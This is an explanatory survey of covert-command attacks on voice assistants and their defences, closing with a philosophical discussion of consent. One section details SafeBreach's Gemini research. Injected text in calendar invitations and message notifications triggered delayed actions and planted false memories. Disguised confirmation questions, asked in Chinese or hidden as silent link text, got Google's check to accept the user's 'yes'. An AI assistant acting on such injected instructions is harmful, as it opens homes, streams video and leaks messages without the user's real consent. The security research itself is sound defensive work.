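Voice match is still worth having. It takes no effort once the user has enrolled, and it can stop a visitor from reading the owner's messages or a child from ordering toys. It also makes attacking many homes with one recording harder. In the 2017 test, 54 of the 89 voices failed to wake the phone, so a command broadcast in a single voice would probably miss many phones that check who said the wake word. To be sure of success, an attacker needs a sample of the owner's voice.

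Adding a PIN can make a blind attack very unlikely to work. If an unrelated voice has a 39% chance of passing voice recognition and three guesses at a four-digit PIN have a 0.03% chance of including the right one, the chance of passing both checks is about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,500.

That calculation assumes the two checks fail independently. This is true for a stranger who is guessing, but not for someone who has recorded the owner unlocking the door, because that one recording contains the wake word, the owner's voice and the PIN.

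## What the user can notice

A covert command that gets past the wake word, the voice match and the PIN may still fail if someone notices it in time. Whether anyone does depends on observability, the degree to which a user can tell what someone asked an assistant to do, what it is doing and what it has done. If the command is to open the front door, a person at home might hear it, or hear the assistant ask for confirmation, before the door opens. While the door is opening, the speaker lights up and replies. Afterwards, the owner may find a notification on their phone or an entry in the assistant's history. A purchase also produces a receipt.

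Each signal misses somebody:

| Signal | Asleep | Away from home | Blind | Deaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command or reply | Only if it wakes them | No | Yes | No |
| Light on the speaker | No | No | No | If they are looking |
| Text on the device's screen | No | No | Only if software reads it aloud | If they are looking |
| Notification on a phone | Only if it wakes them | Yes | Yes, with a screen reader | Yes |
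| History or receipt | Later, if they check | If they check | If they check, with a screen reader | If they check |

A phone notification reaches the most people, but it usually arrives when the assistant has already acted.

### Before the action

Nobody can hear a command sent by ultrasound or laser, so good hearing doesn't help. Whether anyone notices a command in ordinary speech depends on who is at home. If a stranger plays one through an open window, a hearing person would notice it at once, but a deaf person alone in the house may miss it.

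*UbiHearo* (2026) describes phone software that explains nearby sounds to deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and includes a survey of about 100 of them. At home, 71% missed sounds more than once a day. They blamed short sounds, background noise and overlapping sounds, all of which would apply to a brief command spoken while the television is on.

An alert on the phone could help, but "speech detected" would be much less useful than "someone asked to unlock the front door". Of the 85 participants who wanted guidance along with an alert, 79% said that a label for the sound was not enough for them to judge its urgency or decide what to do.

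### Lights and spoken replies

Once the assistant accepts a command, its lights and voice can reveal what is happening. Amazon's *AVS UX Attention System*, a set of design rules for devices with Alexa built in, requires a light that customers can see at a glance in the conditions where they are likely to use the product. Amazon may delay a device's certification if the light is not prominent enough.

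According to Google's *Learn about the lights on your speaker*, owners of its Home Speaker can dim the lights but cannot turn them off while the microphone is on. Google also says that on some of its speakers, four white lights flash twice when the assistant has understood a request but has not answered aloud. A user can therefore see a signal even when the assistant acts without speaking.

Sugawara and colleagues listed three signs that might alert a user to their laser attack: the device's lights, its spoken reply and the laser spot. They found ways to make the last two harder to notice. An attacker can first send a command to turn the volume down, which silenced some devices and made others barely audible. To hide the spot, the researchers used an infrared laser to control a Google Home from about 30 cm away, although they needed a camera to aim it.

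The researchers could not stop the lights from coming on, which they considered a limitation of any attack that injects commands. But the lights only warn users who see them. Amazon gives three metres as the typical distance for talking to a smart speaker, and a light that is obvious at that distance will not help someone in the next room.

### End-to-end unnoticeability

An assistant's spoken reply can alert the user to a command that nobody heard. Xia and colleagues, who hid near-ultrasound commands in sound from ordinary speakers, therefore aimed for what they called end-to-end unnoticeability, which requires both an inaudible signal and a silent reply.

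An attacker can fairly easily keep the user from hearing the phone's replies when the commands come from another device. If a television is playing the commands, for example, the first one can turn down the phone's volume. The television stays as loud as before, so later commands still reach the phone.

An attacker has more difficulty hiding the assistant's replies when the phone plays the attack through its own speaker. With Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, one volume setting controlled both the replies and other audio, so turning down the replies also weakened the sound carrying the next command. Siri on the iPhone had a separate volume for its replies, so the attacker could turn them down to 6% and still play the commands at full strength. In a demonstration, an iPhone XR carried out a command to open a door without an audible reply.

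Ten devices accepted commands from their own speakers, but the researchers could silence the replies on only three, all iPhones. Two MacBooks, which also run Siri, still answered aloud. When the sound came from another device, the researchers silenced the replies on 15 of the 16 devices that accepted commands. The shared volume setting gave other phones some accidental protection, but only against attacks through their own speakers.

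The term "end-to-end" is a little misleading because the definition covers only sound. A screen may still light up, and the command may appear in the assistant's history. Xia and colleagues also assumed that nobody was using the target device, for example because its owner was asleep. The owner would then probably notice nothing at the time, but might find evidence in the morning.

### Whether people notice and understand the signals

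If an attacker silences the reply, the speaker's light may be the user's only signal during the action. Kunchay and Abdullah (2021), in *Assessing Effectiveness and Interpretability of Light Behaviors in Smart Speakers*, surveyed 1,006 smart speaker users in seven countries, who on average correctly identified only 37% of the lights' colours and patterns. That average covers many messages, and users may well know the listening light better than the rarer ones. But someone who sees an unfamiliar pattern could easily take it for a software update.

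More recent studies have mostly looked at phones. Since version 12, Android has shown a small coloured indicator at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (2023), Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues asked 122 Android users to do tasks in simulated versions of popular apps. In one task, the simulated microphone came on while participants were looking for a song in Spotify. Across the tasks, the indicator made no statistically significant difference to whether people realized an app was using the camera or microphone. In a second experiment with 38 people, a more prominent indicator significantly improved awareness.

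An eye-tracking experiment from 2024 helps explain the poor result. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues showed 29 students an indicator for eight seconds while the students answered quizzes or played games. The students often missed the standard indicator, especially when the task was absorbing. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means that people concentrating on one thing can miss something unexpected in plain view. A speaker's light is larger than a dot on a phone, but someone cooking or watching a film may miss it for the same reason.

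People can also see an indicator and misunderstand it. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, studied seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, five of whom had Down syndrome. The researchers turned on screen and audio recording in the background while participants used a weather app. Four participants interpreted the microphone dot by looking at the icon next to it, which showed the Wi-Fi signal or the battery. One guessed it was about charging, because orange usually meant a low battery on his own devices. The sample is too small to estimate how common such mistakes are, but participants knew the study was about security and privacy, so they had more reason than usual to think about what the dot meant.

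A brighter indicator light does not help blind people. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) asked people about 12 situations in which someone nearby was using a camera. Most blind participants said they could never detect it, while most sighted participants could at least sometimes detect phones and security cameras. A spoken reply would suit blind users better, but an attacker may already have turned the volume down. Deaf users may not hear a spoken reply at all, a problem that captions can partly solve. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) used an Amazon Echo Show that captioned Alexa's replies, but users have to be looking at the screen to notice captions.

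People who can hear may also miss a sound they are not expecting. In an experiment reported in *Aware* (2016), a phone made a shutter noise while a simulated attack took a photograph. Only 18% of participants recognized the shutter, and another 4% noticed a sound but didn't recognize it. With an alert designed for the purpose, 82% noticed one attack and 76% noticed another. Everyone who noticed also blocked the attack, because the system gave them a simple gesture for doing so. The results suggest that a well-designed alert can work for most people if it appears before the action is complete and offers a way to stop it.

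### What a spoken "yes" approved

A confirmation question should be easier to notice than a light, because the assistant waits for an answer. But the user has to hear and understand the same question that the software applies their answer to. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how an attacker could make the two questions differ in Google's Gemini voice assistant on Android phones.

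#### The calendar invitations

The work followed *Invitation Is All You Need*, an earlier project that researchers at the same security company presented at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025, according to Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack*. For that project, they placed prompt injections in the text of Google Calendar invitations.

Google's protections stopped such text from immediately triggering an unrelated tool, such as one that controls a house. The SafeBreach researchers therefore wrote instructions telling Gemini to open the windows the next time the user said something harmless, such as "thanks". Johann Rehberger had already published this technique, known as delayed tool invocation. It let the researchers operate household devices, open web addresses and start a video stream from the victim's phone.

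The user did say "thanks" and presumably meant nothing more by it. Google responded by blocking delayed instructions of this kind.

#### Two conversations at once

Or Yair, a researcher at SafeBreach, then looked for a way around the new protection. He used message notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. An attacker only had to send the victim a message through an app such as WhatsApp or Slack, or by SMS, and wait for the victim to ask Gemini about their notifications. The victim did not need to install anything.

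Even without using any tools, the attacker could change what Gemini told the user. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a message from the victim's manager that the manager never sent. The attacker did not need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take a real one from the other notifications. Someone holding the phone could check the original messages, but people often ask for notifications by voice because they are driving or busy with something else.

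Opening a window was harder, because Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old technique. He worked out by trial and error that Google's check probably compared the user's answer with Gemini's previous message. A "yes" could open the window only if that message was a question about the window.

He therefore needed Gemini to ask the question without the user understanding it, and found two ways to do this:

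- Gemini asked about the window in Chinese, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. Someone who knew no Chinese would probably assume a glitch and answer the English question.
- Gemini displayed the question about the window as the text of a link, which its voice skipped. Aloud, it apologized for an error and asked whether the user was there.

In both cases, the user said "yes" to a harmless question and the software treated that answer as permission to open the window. Yair then combined the methods by putting the Chinese question inside the silent link. He called this type of attack Fake Context Alignment because it made the conversation look consistent to Google's check.

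The second method affects people differently from most covert commands. A deaf user reading the screen could see the question about the window, but a hearing driver or a blind person relying on Gemini's voice would miss it. In the combined version, the screen would help only people who read Chinese.

Voice also makes it easier to get an answer from the user, because Gemini automatically opens the microphone after asking a question, and people answer questions like "are you there?" without thinking.

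#### What the answer allowed

In the demonstrations, SafeBreach used these answers to open a window and to make a phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. In the Zoom test, a local server stood in for a trusted website that redirected the phone to the meeting.

Yair also made changes that lasted beyond the conversation, which the calendar attacks had not done. One "yes" made Gemini remember that the victim's name was "Danny". Another created a task to read the victim's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a false fact saved through a phone could also affect its answers on a computer or smart speaker.

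These demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but SafeBreach did not measure how many users would answer "yes", and it gives no success rate for the final version. It inferred how Google's check works from Gemini's behavior. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique outside the research.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated both the injected notifications and the delayed actions by improving its content classifier, the software that screens material for harmful instructions. Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to update anything. Users can also stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

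The details became public more than six months after the fix. SafeBreach still thinks the underlying design is weak because the same model processes the user's requests together with material from other sources. It advises companies to track everything the assistant communicates, including text the user may not perceive. That advice seems right regardless of how well the classifier works. A record of what Gemini displayed would show that it asked about the window, but the user never heard the question, so it is unclear whether the answer counts as consent.

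### Checking what happened afterwards

People who were asleep or away when the assistant acted can learn about it later from histories, notifications and receipts. But these records often show what the software recognized, which may differ from what the user said. If an attacker altered the user's words before they reached the recognizer, the history might contain only the altered version, and the user could easily assume the assistant had misheard.

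People also have to look. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*-style advice is of little use here if nobody opens the log.

*Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) is an interview study of smart speaker users in Saudi homes. Unplugging or muting a speaker keeps it from picking up the next command, but does not show the owner what it has already done.

*Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021) surveyed 153 people about My Activity, the page where Google lets users see and delete records of what they have done. Participants looked at their own records during the survey, which made them less concerned about Google's data collection and more convinced of its benefits. Most said they would not use the page's features or change their behaviour. This suggests that a history can reassure people who have no plans to check it again, although the survey was about privacy, and people might search more carefully if they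 suspected a break-in.

A notification does not depend on the owner remembering to check, but the owner still has to take it seriously. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, two of the seven participants dismissed an email alert about a new sign-in as spam, after an earlier task that involved looking for spam. Other people in the home may receive no alert. If the history and notifications go only to the account holder, a lodger might never learn that the assistant unlocked the door while they were asleep.

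### When a record comes too late

A visible record of an assistant's actions lets users check them and object, but it prevents harm only if someone finds the entry, understands it and responds before the damage is permanent. An owner who checks the history once a week will learn of an action three and a half days later on average.

An owner who notices a mistaken purchase afterwards may still have time to undo it. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a weekly check leaves plenty of time, and an emailed receipt may let the owner cancel before the order ships. Otherwise, the owner has to return something they never ordered, but can usually get the money back.

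If a covert command unlocks a front door, a burglar may need less than a minute to get in. An immediate notification might let an owner at work lock the door again or call a neighbour, but the burglar could already be inside. A log entry that the owner reads that evening cannot prevent the theft.

Other actions fall between these two. If an attacker schedules a task that reads the user's messages every day, a user who finds it on the second day can cancel it but cannot make the first day's messages private again. A false fact in the assistant's memory is easier to correct, although the user may not know which answers it has already affected.

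After a burglary, a record can still show the owner that the assistant opened the door, and when, which may help with an insurance claim or a complaint to the manufacturer. It may also reveal earlier attempts, such as an unexplained command to turn on a lamp the night before. But if the entry contains only the words "open the front door", it cannot show whether they came from a resident, a recording or a laser.

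## How large the security risk is

Researchers who attack voice assistants usually report a success rate. A rate of 90% does not mean that a household has a 90% chance of a break-in, because it applies only once someone with the right equipment is in position and decides to try. Risk combines the chance of a successful attack with the harm it does:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm

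An attack can work almost every time in a laboratory and still add little to the average household's risk if attempts are rare. Suppose that one household in 100,000 faces an attempt each year, 90% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $10,000. With these invented figures, the average loss is 9 cents per household per year. Experiments measure the chance of success under conditions that the researchers choose, but they provide almost no information about how often anyone tries.

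### Comparing the channels

The distances in the table are among the longest that researchers reported, so an attacker in an ordinary home would often have to be closer.

| Channel | Distance to the device | Equipment | Knowledge of the target | Wake word and voice match | Chance of being noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through air | 1.75 m in 2017, later up to 19.8 m | Ultrasonic speakers, amplifier | Device model and position | Needs the wake word, and a matching voice on devices that check | Silent, but the equipment is conspicuous |
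| Ultrasound through a table | About 1.6 m on ordinary tabletops, 9.1 m along an aluminium strip | Vibrating disc under the table | Where the phone will lie, tabletop material | As above | Low unless someone looks under the table |
| Near-ultrasound from ordinary speakers | 4.6 m from the speaker; the attacker can be anywhere | An app, web page or video | Which assistant, which language | As above | Some young people may hear a faint noise |
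| Laser light | 110 m | Laser; telescope and steady mount at long range | Exact position of a microphone, in clear view | As above | Visible spot, unless the laser is infrared |
| Electromagnetic field | 5 cm from a charger, 1.2 m through a headphone cable | Antenna and amplifier, or a tampered charger | Frequencies that the device or cable picks up | As above | Silent, but the equipment is close by |
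| Hidden audio from a speaker | Often 0.3 to 2 m from the speaker; the attacker can be anywhere | Ordinary speaker | The speech model, or a similar one | As above | People hear the sound and may find it odd |
| Hidden audio in a file | None | A recording that the user opens | The model, or a related one | None, because the user has already started the assistant | May sound like a recording made in an echoing room |

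With every channel, the assistant's lights or spoken reply may also alert someone.

*MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) gives 19.8 metres as the range of a later version of DolphinAttack, about 11 times the best distance in the original tests. Electromagnetic attacks remain much harder to carry out from a distance. *MicGuard* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes putting the antenna as close as possible to the target or its USB cable, possibly after stripping the insulation from the wire, and someone who can do that unobserved could probably pick up the phone instead.

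An attacker who uses a laser or an ultrasonic speaker has to be nearby but can choose when to attack. If the command is hidden in a song or video, the attacker can be in another country but depends on the victim to play it. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such an attacker cannot predict when the attack will happen, and that the speaker playing the sound must be close to the assistant. Playing the sound during a phone call lets the attacker choose the timing, but the phone line may distort the signal.

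### What has happened outside the laboratory

Experiments cannot establish how often criminals use inaudible or hidden-audio commands. Xia and colleagues, for example, attacked only their own devices in controlled conditions. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used SafeBreach's Gemini attack outside research, but that attack is only one technique, and it starts with a text message instead of a covert sound.

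A low number of reported crimes would be weak evidence that the risk is small, because victims may mistake an attack for a false activation. The clearest real cases of outsiders controlling people's smart speakers are still broadcasts such as the Burger King advertisement, which used audible speech and did little harm.

However, companies have developed commercial uses for inaudible signals. In 2016, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to 12 app developers about software called Silverpush (FTC, 2016). The software used a phone's microphone to detect "audio beacons", tones from a television that people could not hear. The law firm WilmerHale's *“Audio Beacons” are on the FTC’s Cross-Device Tracking Radar* explains that the beacons were embedded in commercials and other programmes. By recognizing them, an app could log in detail what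 someone watched while their phone was on, for use in targeted advertising.

The developers' apps were available in the Google Play store and appeared to contain the Silverpush code. They asked for microphone access with no evident need for it, and did not mention that they could monitor television viewing even when the app was not in use. The letters warned that developers could be breaking the law against deceptive practices if they implied they were not collecting this data when they were. Silverpush had said publicly that its service was not in use in the United States, so the letters are evidence of what the apps could do but do not establish that anyone used them to track American viewers.

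The beacons show that a business can use ordinary televisions to send signals to phones without their owners hearing anything. One version of Xia and colleagues' attack reaches its target the same way. But a beacon is not a covert command, because no assistant mistakes it for speech and the app that picks it up was designed to listen for it.

### Removing ultrasound or finding its traces

The most direct defence against ultrasonic commands is to remove the ultrasound before the microphone's circuits can turn it into speech. This would require another filter in front of the amplifier, because the existing low-pass filter comes after it.

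Ning and colleagues explain that, in practice, most microphones are closed chips that a device maker cannot easily alter, and that an external filter would need its own sensor and power supply. The filter might also act too late, since some distortion arises before the amplifier, and it would not stop a laser.

#### Leftover distortion

Software can instead look for the distortion that squaring leaves beside the recovered command, as Roy and colleagues' detector, LipRead, does. A voice consists of narrow bands of frequencies, each about 20 Hz wide, and the lowest is above 50 Hz. When a microphone squares the signal, two tones within one band produce a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 200 and 210 Hz, for example, produce one at 10 Hz, where natural speech has almost no energy.

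Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce low-frequency energy, so its presence alone is not enough to identify an attack. LipRead also checks whether this energy rises and falls with the voice. It then checks whether the peaks of the sound wave are larger on the positive side, since the square of a number is never negative.

Roy and colleagues tested LipRead on five hours of human commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones. They report that 97% of its alarms were real attacks (precision) and that it caught 98% of attacks (recall). In quiet homes, both figures averaged 99%. Very loud background noise caused slightly more false alarms but almost no missed attacks.

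Roy and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, LipRead, with about 4,000 altered commands. An attacker could try to cancel the distortion with a second sound, but low-frequency sound and ultrasound reach the microphone differently, so the attacker cannot calculate the right signal. Adding noise made the low frequencies match the voice less closely but also raised their energy. In tests with four kinds of added noise, LipRead's accuracy stayed above 99%. The researchers acknowledge that they have not formally proved that a better-designed signal would fail.

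Later researchers are less confident in this approach. Xia and colleagues argue that a specially crafted signal, such as the one in their own attack, can evade detectors of this type. Ning and colleagues recorded the same attack 30 times on each of several phones and found that the three features LipRead measures differed between phones by 17%, 22% and 81%. The detector accepted the attack as legitimate speech on an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro, so a threshold that works on one phone may fail on another.

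Xia and colleagues' defence relies on their attack signal lying between 16 and 22 kHz, a range that devices can record directly. If the microphone picks up the signal strongly enough for the assistant to recover a command, software should also be able to detect the original near-ultrasound. The defence missed no attacks and raised no false alarms, but they tested it only in simulation because the assistants they had were closed to outside software.

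#### Comparing several microphones

Ultrasound and speech also spread differently around a device. A 500 Hz sound wave is about 69 cm long and bends easily around a smart speaker 10 cm wide. A 25 kHz wave is only 1.4 cm long, so the speaker blocks much of the sound from reaching microphones on its far side. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2021) used these differences in *EarArray* to detect attacks without looking for distortion. They built two test devices, one with three microphones, like a phone, and one with five, like a smart speaker. Their software detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and identified the attacker's direction with 98%.

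EarArray needs at least three microphones, preferably facing different ways. The team counted seven on an Amazon Echo and four on an iPhone XR, but only two on a Google Home, and every smart speaker on their list had all its microphones on the top surface. Before EarArray, Roy and colleagues tried a simpler check of this kind and defeated it by aiming two ultrasonic beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the differences between microphones. A serious attacker would presumably try the same thing against EarArray.

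#### Lasers and electromagnetic fields

Most detectors cover only ultrasound, but MicGuard also covers lasers and electromagnetic fields. It works in two stages, the first of which checks for a constant tone left by the carrier. For example, if some of a strong 32 kHz carrier gets past the filter, a device that takes 48,000 measurements a second records it as a false tone at 16 kHz.

Electromagnetic attacks and lasers whose brightness directly follows the speech leave no such tone. The second stage therefore measures disorder in the recording's frequencies and compares it with normal audio. MicGuard achieved an average AUC of 98% across 16 phones, tablets, recorders and sensors. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen normal recording.

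### Learning what normal speech looks like

A detector trained on examples of attacks may miss an attack that differs from them. In *Learning Normality is Enough*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a detector called NormDetect only on normal audio. It summarizes the frequencies in a new recording, finds the most similar patterns it learned from normal speech, and tries to rebuild the recording from them. This works well for ordinary speech but produces a larger error for an attack, which is how NormDetect detects it.

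The researchers tested NormDetect on 383,320 samples from 24 devices. Its AUC was 99.48%. Its equal error rate was 2.23%, meaning that at the threshold where it misses attacks and wrongly flags genuine commands at the same rate, each rate is 2.23%.

These results are good, but they cover only the attacks in the test set. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a signal until the detector rebuilt it with little error, much as attackers adjust hidden-audio commands against a speech model.

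#### Why most alarms would be false

NormDetect's 2.23% error rate would cause trouble in a home even if attackers did not adapt. At 20 genuine commands a day, it would wrongly flag about one every two days (20 × 0.0223 ≈ 0.45 a day).

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of commands that are attacks and e is the equal error rate,

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

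If one command in a million were an attack, then over a million commands the detector would have about a 98% chance of catching the attack and would wrongly flag about 22,300 genuine commands. Only about one alarm in 23,000 would be real. A household giving 20 commands a day would take 137 years to reach a million.

| Commands that are attacks | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
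| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 230 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 3 |

LipRead's 97% precision has the same problem, because more than half of the recorded hours in that test were attacks. Precision would be far lower in a home where attacks are rare.

If one command in a million is an attack, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real, without the detector missing many more attacks. A more realistic solution is to use the detector only where an attack would do serious harm. If a household unlocks its door by voice once a day and the assistant checks only that command, the household would get about eight false alarms a year. Asking the owner to repeat the request or use their phone would be a small nuisance. Some proposed systems instead disable the microphone after an alarm, which would be hard to justify if almost every alarm were false.

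### Covers and jamming

Physical barriers avoid the problem of false alarms because they do not have to decide whether a command is genuine. MetaGuardian is a 3D-printed resin cover that fits over a microphone. For phones, it is a clip 40 mm long and 15 mm thick. It contains small cavities that absorb sound at particular frequencies, in the way that a bottle resonates when someone blows across the top. A cavity's frequency is approximately

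f = v / 4(h + r)

where v is the speed of sound (343 metres a second), h is the cavity's depth and r is the radius of its neck. If h and r add up to 3.43 mm, the cavity absorbs sound at about 25 kHz.

One cavity blocks only a narrow range of frequencies, so blocking everything from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 cavities. Ning and colleagues placed three cavities 0.1 mm apart, close enough to interact and block a wider range. In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. If that figure refers to sound pressure, the recovered command would have about 2% of its normal strength, because its strength depends on the square of the incoming sound pressure.

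Hidden-audio commands need a different defense because blocking their frequencies would also damage ordinary speech. A coiled passage in the cover strongly amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz, where attackers often alter the audio, so their carefully calculated pattern no longer works. Ordinary commands depend more on lower frequencies, and the covered devices still recognized all of them in tests with synthetic voices and 20 volunteers.

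The researchers tested the cover on nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a HomePod mini and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. With the cover in use, all ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks failed at the longest ranges reported for them, and more than 93% failed from 50 cm. The cover succeeded against five hidden-audio attacks more than 97% of the time, even from 10 cm. The researchers ran these tests in a fairly quiet laboratory, but the cover also disrupted most attack words in loud noise and while the user was moving.

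In their laser tests, Ning and colleagues found that no light passed through the cover from the five angles they tried, but they did not send spoken commands by laser to a covered device. Each smart speaker cover protects only one microphone. Sugawara and colleagues needed to light only one, so an Echo with seven microphones would need seven covers.

The cover's frequencies are fixed, and its designers leave for future work how to handle attackers who adapt, for example by switching frequencies. The cover does not protect against electromagnetic attacks, and it may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition.

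Liu and colleagues, who improved the tabletop attack, propose that a phone jam ultrasonic commands by continuously playing an ultrasonic signal through its own speaker, which leaves ordinary speech recognizable. They trained the signal against attacks with random timing and carrier frequency, because a defender cannot know either in advance. It blocked more than 98% of attempts across three types of attack. The EarArray paper objects to earlier defences of this kind because constant ultrasound may cause headaches or nausea and drive away pets. Liu and colleagues' signal can be weaker because the phone's speaker is close to its microphone, but people and animals would be exposed to it for much longer than to an attack.

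### What manufacturers have done

Owners can buy or print a cover, but most software defences would need the manufacturer's help. Many smart speakers do not give outside software access to the sound they record. Phones usually do not let apps record from each microphone separately, although the phone's own assistant can use several at once. These restrictions also make it hard for outsiders to find out which defences a product already contains.

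Tests on finished products offer indirect evidence of how well they are protected against ultrasound. Ning and colleagues list all nine of their devices as vulnerable to the three ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks they reproduced. The devices ran fairly recent software, including iOS 18 and Android 14. Liu and colleagues also succeeded in attacking two phones released in 2024. Any protection these devices had against ultrasound was not enough to stop the attacks.

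The protections companies have described work at other stages. Amazon uses audio fingerprints to help keep its speakers from responding to known broadcasts, Google screens messages for injected instructions, and all three major companies restrict voice unlocking in some way.

Voice match also seems to have improved. Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers with two research models and two commercial services. SpeechBrain, an open voice-matching system, accepted copies made with every method, but no copy made from a short sample woke Apple's Siri or Samsung's Bixby. The services' high-quality mode needed many more recordings, and even with the best method, at least half of the copies failed. In the 2017 test, even unrelated synthetic voices had often woken an iPhone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer checks learn how the owner says the wake phrase as well as how the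 voice sounds. However, cloning has improved since 2023, and Alexa did not check the speaker's voice before waking.

### Do the practical obstacles keep the risk low?

When the DolphinAttack results appeared, a post on the security company Tripwire's blog, *How hackers could send secret commands to speech recognition systems with ultrasound*, advised readers not to worry too much about them. An attacker had to be within about six feet, and owners could limit the damage by changing the wake phrase or restricting what a locked phone would do.

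Ning and colleagues note that close-range ultrasound attacks typically need speaker arrays, amplifiers and external power supplies, which are hard to hide. Hiding the equipment matters less at longer range, but Roy and colleagues could not get their signal through closed doors and windows. A burglar outside a house may therefore find it easier to force the door than to use a speaker array.

Wang and colleagues offer the best experimental support for this view. They played the distorted commands from the 2016 *Hidden Voice Commands* study to newer assistants from about 50 cm away. The Echo responded to two of ten, Google Home and Cortana to one each, and Siri and Bixby to none. When the researchers uploaded the recordings as files, speech recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft still transcribed nine or ten out of ten, so software could still recognize the commands even though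 they rarely worked when played aloud to an assistant.

Attackers also have trouble designing new hidden commands for a product whose model they cannot inspect. Wang and colleagues describe one method that needed up to 30,000 queries to a commercial service. That many queries cost money and may exceed the service's limits.

However, their survey did not test ultrasound or lasers. Newer hidden-audio attacks, such as Xu and colleagues' altered music, have worked better against commercial assistants, so the failure of an old attack does not necessarily make the next one less likely to succeed.

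Xia and colleagues' attack answers the argument about equipment more directly because it uses the victim's own speakers. A video containing a covert command can reach many homes at almost no extra cost, while a laser attacks one device at a time. If a million households played the video and the command worked in only 0.1% of them, it would still affect 1,000 households. But a company could more easily detect and block the same message or purchase request if it appeared in that many accounts, so a widespread attack might not last long.

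The harm from each successful attack has probably grown as well. In 2017, typical examples included opening a malicious website, making a call or switching on airplane mode. Current assistants can do far more with one accepted command. The potential harm is greatest in homes that have connected an assistant to their locks, messages and payment accounts. A hidden command could do little damage in a home where the assistant only plays music and sets timers.

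## When a user has consented to an action

Whether an owner who sets up an assistant has consented to a particular action it takes depends on what consent requires. Philosophers have studied that question mainly in medicine, sexual ethics and property.

An act that would otherwise wrong someone becomes permissible when that person consents to it. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) gives the example of taking someone's mug, which violates the owner's rights unless the owner has given permission. The same is true of opening someone's front door.

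### The usual conditions

Consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, has enough information and agrees voluntarily, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. In medicine, the person normally also has to express agreement, though not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe can be enough. Another encyclopedia entry called *Informed Consent* divides the information condition into disclosure, what the other party tells the person, and comprehension, what the person understands.

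Any of these conditions can fail with a voice assistant. A four-year-old who asks it to open the door may not be competent to decide. A user who does not know that their answer will start a paid subscription lacks information. An owner who unlocks the door because a burglar is threatening them does not act voluntarily, even if the assistant receives the right voice and PIN.

A person can consent to an act without knowing everything about it. Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily tell patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know. If the second standard applied to shopping by voice, a buyer would need to know the item and the price, but not which data centre processed the order.

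Telling someone a fact does not guarantee that they understand it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that consent requires people to be competent, act voluntarily and understand what they are authorizing. Philosophers dispute how much understanding this takes. Some accept consent from a person who did not take in a clear explanation but had a fair chance to understand it. A user who ignored a clearly spoken question had that chance, unlike one who could not hear it.

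People also consent to an act under a particular description. A patient who agrees to an intimate examination as a test for cancer has not agreed to the same touching for another purpose. An owner who asks an assistant to let a friend in has not agreed to let in a stranger waiting behind the friend.

### A state of mind, an act or both

Philosophers disagree about what a competent, informed and willing person must do to consent. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* (Dougherty, 2019) contrasts the Mental View, that consent is entirely a state of mind, with the Behavioral View, that it requires outward behaviour.

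*Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the Mental View, which holds that consent is an attitude a person can have without telling anyone. In one of its examples, Jane wants Jim to come to her party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim he is not welcome, but Jim comes anyway. On this view, Jane consented even though nobody told Jim. Dougherty replies that Jane did express her decision, to Ken, so a Behavioral View can also count Jim as having her consent.

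A purely mental account of consent makes it hard for other people to know what they may do. Bolinger imagines a world where only a person's real desires count. In it, Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, to perform an operation that would probably improve his life. Even if he asks clearly, he may discover halfway through that he did not want it, and Beth would then have seriously wronged him. Because of this risk, a careful surgeon would have reason to refuse almost everyone.

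Hybrid accounts of consent require a person both to have an attitude and to communicate it. The attitude remains hidden, so Beth would still be unsure whether consent was given. Bolinger concludes that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, even if the speaker does not intend to consent.

Suppose an attacker uses a laser to send "open the front door" while the owner is asleep. On the Mental View, the owner has not consented, because they have made no decision about the door. Nor have they consented on the other accounts, because they have communicated nothing. Bolinger's account gives the same result, since the communication has to be the owner's own.

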